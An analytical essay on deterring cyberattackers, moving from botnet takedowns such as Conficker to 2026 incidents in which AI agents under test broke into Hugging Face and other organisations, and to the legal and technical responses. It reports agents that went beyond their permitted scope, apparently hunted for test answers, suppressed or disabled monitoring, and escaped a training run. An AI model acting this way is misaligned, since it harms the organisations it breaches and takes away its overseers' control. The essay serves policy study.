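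The thefts have since grown. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. Chainalysis estimated that the country stole about $2 billion that year, up from roughly $1.3 billion in 2024, and at least $6.75 billion since records began. Bybit accounts for three-quarters of the 2025 figure, so the annual totals depend heavily on whether one very large theft succeeds. Even so, the indictments clearly did not stop the thefts. Identifying the thieves may help exchanges recognise and freeze stolen money, but that depends on the exchanges, not on the thieves' fear of prison.

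### GameOver Zeus and Conficker

The best evidence about technical defences comes from two botnets whose infected computers stayed online after the operators lost control of them. One was GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords and distributed ransomware. Like Sality, it had no central server. In June 2014, police and researchers cut its operators off. American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running it, and the FBI later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but he remained free.

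New versions appeared within weeks, and *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) described the takedown as a "tug of war" between attackers and defenders. Police do not necessarily expect a takedown to last. European participants in the Emotet operation told Wilde and Landi, for their Carnegie Endowment study, that they had expected the botnet to return within months and considered its absence for almost a year a success.

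Conficker, a worm that spread through a flaw in Windows, appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft had released a fix. A third of computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. Like much of the malware on Avalanche, Conficker used a domain generation algorithm, which produced 250 domain names a day. Microsoft, domain registries and researchers formed a working group to block or register them all.

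The group twice made small mistakes in March 2009, and the attackers used them to update some of the machines. The new version generated 50,000 domain names a day and could also pass updates directly between computers. In April the attackers used the botnet to sell fake antivirus software for $50 to $100 a copy, and nearly a million people bought it. The attackers then lost control of most of the botnet and eventually abandoned it.

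Police did not arrest anyone connected with the antivirus fraud until mid-2011, when infections were already falling, so the arrests did not start the decline. Fear of arrest could still have helped persuade the attackers to give up, because police had stepped up their search after the fraud and Microsoft had offered a $250,000 reward. But the working group had also made the botnet much less useful, which would have given the attackers a reason to leave even if they had not feared arrest.

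Asghari and colleagues used records from the blocked domains to estimate how quickly people cleaned their computers. They divided the number of infected machines in 62 countries by the number of broadband customers and fitted a curve to each country's figures. After a peak of H machines at time P, the number of infected machines at time t was:

infected machines = H × e^(−γ × (t − P))

The weekly rate of decline, γ, was 0.009 in the median country, which therefore lost 37% of its infections in a year (1 − e^(−0.009 × 52)) and took about a year and a half to halve them. Infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had long gone.

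Conficker infections did not fall measurably faster in the six countries whose national programmes helped internet providers warn customers with infected computers than they did elsewhere (p = 0.54). One possible reason is that providers ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. A country's level of digital development and its use of unlicensed software explained 78% of the differences in how badly countries were affected at the peak, after adjusting for the use of vulnerable versions of Windows. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that Microsoft will disable their software. Automatic updates may therefore have done more good than the warnings, although a comparison between countries cannot prove it.

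Some computers that nobody had cleaned of Conficker were safe from its operators but had been infected by another attacker. About 15% of the internet addresses that GameOver Zeus used in late 2014 also appeared in Conficker's records. That figure is uncertain because several computers can share an address, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%.

Blocking Conficker's domain names worked for years without relying on arrests or deterrence, but people had to keep blocking them, as they later did with Avalanche. Where defenders had only threats and sanctions, attackers beyond the reach of police usually changed their names, software or hosting companies and carried on. GameOver Zeus falls between these cases, because its operators lost their machines but could still release new malware.

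Most of these attackers were after money, which limited the damage they wanted to do. A ransomware group needs its victims to survive long enough to pay, and DarkSide said after the pipeline attack that it wanted to earn money and not cause problems for society. That may have been an excuse, but it was also a sensible business policy. WannaCry's creators were less careful. Their worm spread automatically to any vulnerable computer it found, including those in hospitals, and earned them very little.

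## Can an AI attacker be identified, deterred or punished?

WannaCry's creators were careless, but they chose to release their worm. In 2026, AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into several organisations during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, without anyone telling them to. Investigators traced the agents to these companies, in the best-documented case within days. A court can penalise a company, though it cannot jail a program. By mid-November 2026 no charges were publicly known, and lawyers disagreed about whether anyone had committed a crime. There is no sign that the threat of punishment affected the agents, so deterrence depends on the people who build and run them.

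### Who noticed the intrusions?

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the best-documented intrusion with its own monitoring system, which uses language models to pick out suspicious activity. Staff then closed the weaknesses the intruder had used, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. It knew that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model or who was running it.

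OpenAI needed four more days to recognise its own agents. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July its security software flagged odd activity in a test of its models' hacking skills, but staff did not at first connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI gives this chronology in its technical report. It named itself publicly on 21 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

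The attack ended a week before OpenAI's discovery. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, dated 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face seems to have stopped the intruder by ordinary technical means before anybody knew whose it was.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed the records of its own hacking tests and discovered that its Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organisations. Two of the three had not noticed, according to Mondaq (2026). A configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models' instructions stated that they had no access. The tests went back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026), so an intrusion may have gone unnoticed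 for about three months. Anthropic could trace the agents easily because it held the records, but the two organisations that had noticed nothing had no reason to investigate.

Meta said that a similar mistake had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and Google later disclosed something comparable (Los Angeles Times, *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*). Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI's agents also took data from Australian government websites. The agents targeted the Medicare portal in June, but OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the Australian intrusions until the end of September.

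In May 2026, hundreds of malicious packages flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, and its managers had to stop accepting new accounts. Independent researchers later linked the flood to OpenAI's agents because some package names contained "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Package names and code style are weaker evidence than matching credentials, since anyone can put "oai" in a package name.

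Nobody outside the companies knows how many such cases there are. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and it had made 27 incidents public by the time the state sued. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI has also warned dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems.

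Tracing the agents behind the Hugging Face attack was quick compared with the hunt for IntelBroker, which took at least two years. It was quick because the company running the agents kept detailed logs and was willing to share what it found. A criminal running similar agents would not keep such logs or share any findings.

### Does hacking law need a human?

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised. An AI agent cannot be a defendant because it is not a legal person, and no employee of OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have asked for a break-in.

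Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". The comparison shows how serious the conduct was, but it also assumes the criminal intent that prosecutors would have to prove. Leonard Bailey, who used to run a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, would not bring such a case under current law. Johnson (2026) quotes both men in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, along with the attorney Elimu Kajunju, who thinks that only the first company to have such an accident can plead ignorance, and that after three or four incidents the next one is at least knowing.

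Kajunju's argument gets stronger with each new incident, but a company that knows its agents sometimes escape does not necessarily know that a particular agent is breaking into a particular computer today. That state of mind is closer to recklessness, and Mondaq cites a provision of the Act that covers anyone who recklessly causes damage. However, the same provision requires that the person "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so recklessness about the access is not enough.

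The precedents that Mondaq cites have the same limit, because the defendants meant to reach other people's machines. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and done damage without further direction from him, but he had released a program whose function was to enter other machines. In a 2021 case against Porsche, the company had meant to send a software update to its customers' vehicles and had damaged them by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, ran tests that were supposed to stay inside their own systems, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that running a hacking test with weakened safeguards amounts to intending the break-in that followed.

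The FBI's director, Kash Patel, seems unlikely to pursue the companies over their tests. He told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". None of the companies' tests would meet that standard. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, was less specific and promised to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. In June, President Trump ordered prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That order covers a criminal who directs an agent more clearly than a company that loses control of one.

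Victims may not press for charges either. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. His company did not sue, and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, considers this a rational choice for a smaller firm that depends on the rest of the industry, but it means that a victim's decision not to pursue a case is weak evidence of whether the conduct deserves punishment.

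### What the states and Congress have done

Instead of hacking law, state attorneys general have mostly used consumer-protection law, which lets them argue that a company misled the public about its safeguards. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a demand by 15 states. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* reports that Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI on 24 August to examine whether its controls broke state consumer law. California sent its own subpoena in September and complained that OpenAI had replied mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted documents.

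California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and deceiving people about its testing. The attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the state's claims.

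The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each entity would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each person OpenAI had misled, each entity would owe $2.5 billion for a million people. California also wants OpenAI to give up its profits from the disputed practices and wants a judge to order changes. The ordered changes could matter more than the fines because they would apply to future tests.

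A private lawsuit filed in September also seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Its central claim is that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

Arizona has gone furthest towards criminal charges. On 18 November its attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. Thomas notes in *Arizona investigating OpenAI, other firms over possible rogue agents* that she named neither the banks nor the other companies, and that an investigation need not lead to charges.

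Members of Congress have introduced bills, but none has become law. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced one that would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley's support for new rules puts him in disagreement with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Dickinson Wright reports that a large AI provider has changed its contracts to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract can move the cost of civil claims from the provider to a customer who knows much less about the system.

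House Republicans proposed a quite different approach in November, the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could recommend changes but not enforce them, and its findings would not expose anyone to civil or criminal liability, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The proposal gives up the threat of punishment, perhaps to encourage companies to speak more openly.

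### Punishing the company instead

Darryl Slabe, a research fellow who works on AI liability, proposes a criminal offence that would not require proof of intent. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a legal threshold and that the defendant company had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so harm caused during a test would count. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

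Slabe borrows the structure from a 2023 British law, under which a large organisation commits an offence if someone associated with it commits fraud for its benefit. The organisation can avoid conviction by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. He thinks the company should carry the burden of proof because it has the evidence about its own procedures.

Slabe compares his proposed offence with two other ideas. Mihailis Diamantis would treat an AI system that a company controls and benefits from as if it were an employee, so that the company would be responsible for the system's acts under existing American doctrine. Slabe objects that this ignores how careful the company was, and that courts would still have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Gabriel Weil would make developers pay for any damage, however careful they had been, as keepers of wild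 animals already do. Slabe is sympathetic to this rule for compensation but thinks a criminal conviction should require fault, because it is meant to condemn.

All three ideas rest on the same reply to the worry about AI attackers: the system may be indifferent to prison, but its developer has money, executives and a reputation to lose. A company facing a penalty has to decide how much care to take. Let B be the yearly cost of a precaution, q₀ the chance of a serious intrusion without it, q₁ the chance with it, t the chance that investigators trace the intrusion and win in court, and f the penalty. Under Weil's rule the company gains by taking the precaution if:

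B < (q₀ − q₁) × t × f

Suppose, with invented figures, that better isolation of tests costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an intrusion from 20% to 5%. Investigators succeed half the time, and the penalty is then $120 million. The precaution cuts the company's expected penalties by 0.15 × 0.5 × $120 million = $9 million a year, so a company that cared only about money would not pay for it.

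Under Slabe's rule, a company that took the precaution would be acquitted even if an intrusion followed. It would avoid the whole expected penalty of 0.20 × 0.5 × $120 million = $12 million, so the precaution would save more than it cost. This assumes that a court can recognise good precautions. Weil's rule has a different advantage, since a company that pays for every accident also has a reason to run fewer dangerous tests.

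The chance of being traced matters as much here as it does for a burglar, and it depends heavily on the company itself. Anthropic found its three intrusions in its own records, and two of the victims would probably never have known. If finding an intrusion can lead to a conviction, a company has a reason not to look. Slabe's defence reduces this problem, because a firm that reviewed its records could cite the review as due diligence. But a firm that already suspects its precautions were poor would still have a reason not to look, so a law would probably also have to punish failure to keep and check the records.

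The harm threshold could also be a problem, because the attack that prompted Slabe's proposal might not meet it, depending on how high the law set it. The agents accessed Hugging Face's internal data and credentials, but the only customer content they accessed was five datasets.

No court has yet imposed a penalty of this kind, so it is unclear how well companies respond to such threats. Anthropic searched its records within days of OpenAI's disclosure and published what it found, and OpenAI created a disclosure framework in September. Neither company had been convicted, but the prospect of conviction, the risk of losing customers or concern about the incidents could have prompted them to act. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped from a training run, according to California's complaint.

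### Three kinds of AI attacker

Whether the police have anyone to arrest depends on who stands behind the system.

| Attacker | Whom the authorities could pursue | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal using AI | The criminal, if he is a reachable person | Criminals in safe havens |
| An agent with a known developer or operator | The company, and perhaps its officers | Companies in countries that will not cooperate |
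| A system that runs with neither | Nobody, except perhaps whoever released it | The system itself |

A criminal who uses AI still chooses victims, rents computers and collects money, and investigators can still follow the traces this leaves. AI could raise or lower his risk of arrest. At the 0.3% risk per attack used earlier, an intruder who used AI to make 400 attacks a year instead of 40 would raise his yearly chance of arrest from 11% to about 70%. But if AI also removed the habits and mistakes that identify people, and the risk per attack fell to 0.03%, his yearly chance of arrest would stay at 11% while he did ten times the damage.

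Arresting someone who runs AI agents might also achieve less than arresting a ransomware affiliate, whose attacks stop when he is in custody. Agents that already have instructions and prepaid accounts could carry on until the money runs out, and their operator might not know how to stop them.

Every intrusion described above that investigators have explained involved an agent with a known developer. Usually the same company had built the model and was running it, which made responsibility easier to assign than it will often be. When a customer runs a developer's model through an account, each can blame the other. When someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, the developer may not know that person is using it. Slabe's offence applies to a defendant who both developed and deployed the system, so it might not cover an operator who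 only deployed it, but the Hawley–Murphy bill would.

There is no confirmed case of an AI system carrying out attacks with no developer or operator in control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used outside accounts and computers to store files and relay traffic, but the models ran at OpenAI, whose staff could stop them. For a few days, though, the attack looked to Hugging Face much like one by a system that nobody controlled. The company could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. If the evidence had led only to stolen accounts, the police would have had no one to question.

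The nearest historical case to an abandoned AI attacker is the Conficker worm, which stayed on nearly a million machines long after its creators had abandoned it. Conficker could only follow its prewritten instructions, whereas an AI system might find new ways into computers by itself.

### Could a penalty change a machine's choices?

In *Hard AI Crime*, the legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) ask whether sanctions could deter an AI system directly. They consider cases in which an AI does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no person or machine is to blame, such as when a trading agent manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They suggest that a machine that weighs gains against losses can count a sanction as a loss, so the law can deter it without treating it as guilty. Such a machine would resemble the calculating offender in Becker's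 model more closely than most human offenders do.

Deterrence works only if the penalty counts in whatever the system is pursuing. Hugging Face's investigators believe that the agents were looking for the answers to their test instead of solving it. A fine paid by OpenAI would not have deterred an agent pursuing a high score, but a lower score might have. Suppose a stolen answer is worth 1 point, honest work on an impossible task is worth 0, and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected penalty then exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than 5 points.

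A system can also respond to a penalty by becoming harder to catch. If it cuts the chance of detection to 5%, a 6-point penalty lowers its expected score by only 0.3 points, and cheating again gives it a net gain. This concern is realistic. According to the Associated Press's account of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Becker's model treats the chance of punishment as mostly outside the offender's control, but an agent with access to the monitoring system may be able to change it.

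It is also doubtful that today's agents make such calculations consistently. Training gives a model tendencies, which may not add up to the stable preferences that the theory requires. If the developer sets the penalty in points, the penalty is part of the machine's design and will do nothing about a system whose developer is careless, hostile or gone.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a court could sensibly convict the machine itself. The best argument for doing so is that it could deter owners, whatever the machine's goals. If a court ordered a valuable system destroyed, its owner would lose the investment, and other owners would take more care. A conviction could also express society's disapproval. Abbott and Sarch nonetheless conclude that modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability,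 would be better. In 2026 destroying a model would have cost its developer money, but so would a fine, which would not require putting the model on trial.

Another approach is to build AI systems that obey the law whether or not anyone would punish them. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse orders to break important laws, partly because an agent that obeys any order would make an ideal henchman. This removes the need to detect and punish each offence, but it assumes that training can make agents reliably obey the law and that developers want them to.

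The 2026 tests show two further difficulties with relying on AI models to obey the law. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack, and this might also have removed any habit of following the law. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a closed environment. A model that believed this could have broken into a real company thinking it was part of the exercise, with no reason to think that any law applied. Obeying the law requires knowing the facts, and prosecutors face much the same problem when they have to show what a defendant knew.

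Others propose giving AI systems something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue that a system able to own property and make enforceable contracts would have reasons to cooperate with people, because conflict would put its future gains at risk. Becker similarly argued that a good legal income makes crime less attractive.

Suppose an agent has 100 units of savings, could gain 10 from an attack and would lose everything if caught. The attack is worthwhile at a 5% chance of detection, where the expected loss is 5, but not at 20%, where it is 20. The threat of losing savings works only if the agent values them and expects to use them. An agent that exists only until the end of one test can't spend its savings later, and one that has already lost them has nothing more to lose. Several copies of an agent could also pursue the same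 goal while only one risked its savings. The risk of losing property might therefore deter a long-lived system that trades with people, but it would have given the Hugging Face agents little reason to stop.

### Shutting down, cutting off and retraining

If there is no person to arrest, the authorities or the developer can try to disable the AI system. This works only if they find every working copy.

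OpenAI's cleanup in July took nine days, although everything was on its own systems and its staff were cooperating. The company stopped the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved and locked their weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and those derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version still running with little traffic and closed it. The company put the models in restricted storage and removed the copies it could find from their original locations.

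Speed is another difficulty. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed the escape on 20 September within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The agents at Hugging Face took 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which averages about 180 an hour even if they are spread over four full days. At that rate, two hours would allow about 360 actions. A company can shorten the delay by letting software stop a run without human approval, but false alarms would then interrupt harmless work.

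When the developer cannot or will not act, cutting off computing power may work. Advanced models generally need specialised chips, and whoever owns the chips can refuse to run them. A cloud company could close an attacker's account without waiting for an arrest, just as hosting companies disconnected botnet servers. But this becomes less effective as capable models need less equipment. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with an open-weight model on its own machines after commercial models had refused to process the attack data, and a commenter on its disclosure claimed that four small computers would be enough to run the same model. If that is right, no cloud provider could cut off an attacker who ran it on their own computers.

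Retraining aims to change the system's behaviour while keeping it in use. A developer can test a retrained model thousands of times before using it again, which is an advantage over prison, since prison does little to make offenders behave better after release. But training may reward the model for only appearing to behave well in tests. California's complaint mentions an OpenAI research report that found models harder to supervise as they become more capable, which would also make it harder to check that retraining had worked.

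Copying weakens all of these measures. Jailing a hacker takes his skills out of use, but deleting one copy of a model leaves every other copy with the same skills. If a search had a 95% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others, it would remove a single copy 95% of the time, all 20 copies about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and all 100 copies less than 1% of the time. Retraining has the same limit, because a developer's corrected version does not replace copies that other people hold. Once the weights of an open model are public, its developer cannot recall them.

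Copies of an AI model also share weaknesses. A trick that fools one copy, or a filter that recognises its attacks, will probably work on the others until someone modifies them. Developers can correct every copy they control at once, which police cannot do with criminals. The value of shutting down, cutting off and retraining copies therefore depends mostly on how many are outside the developer's control before the first intrusion, and on whether anyone notices that intrusion.
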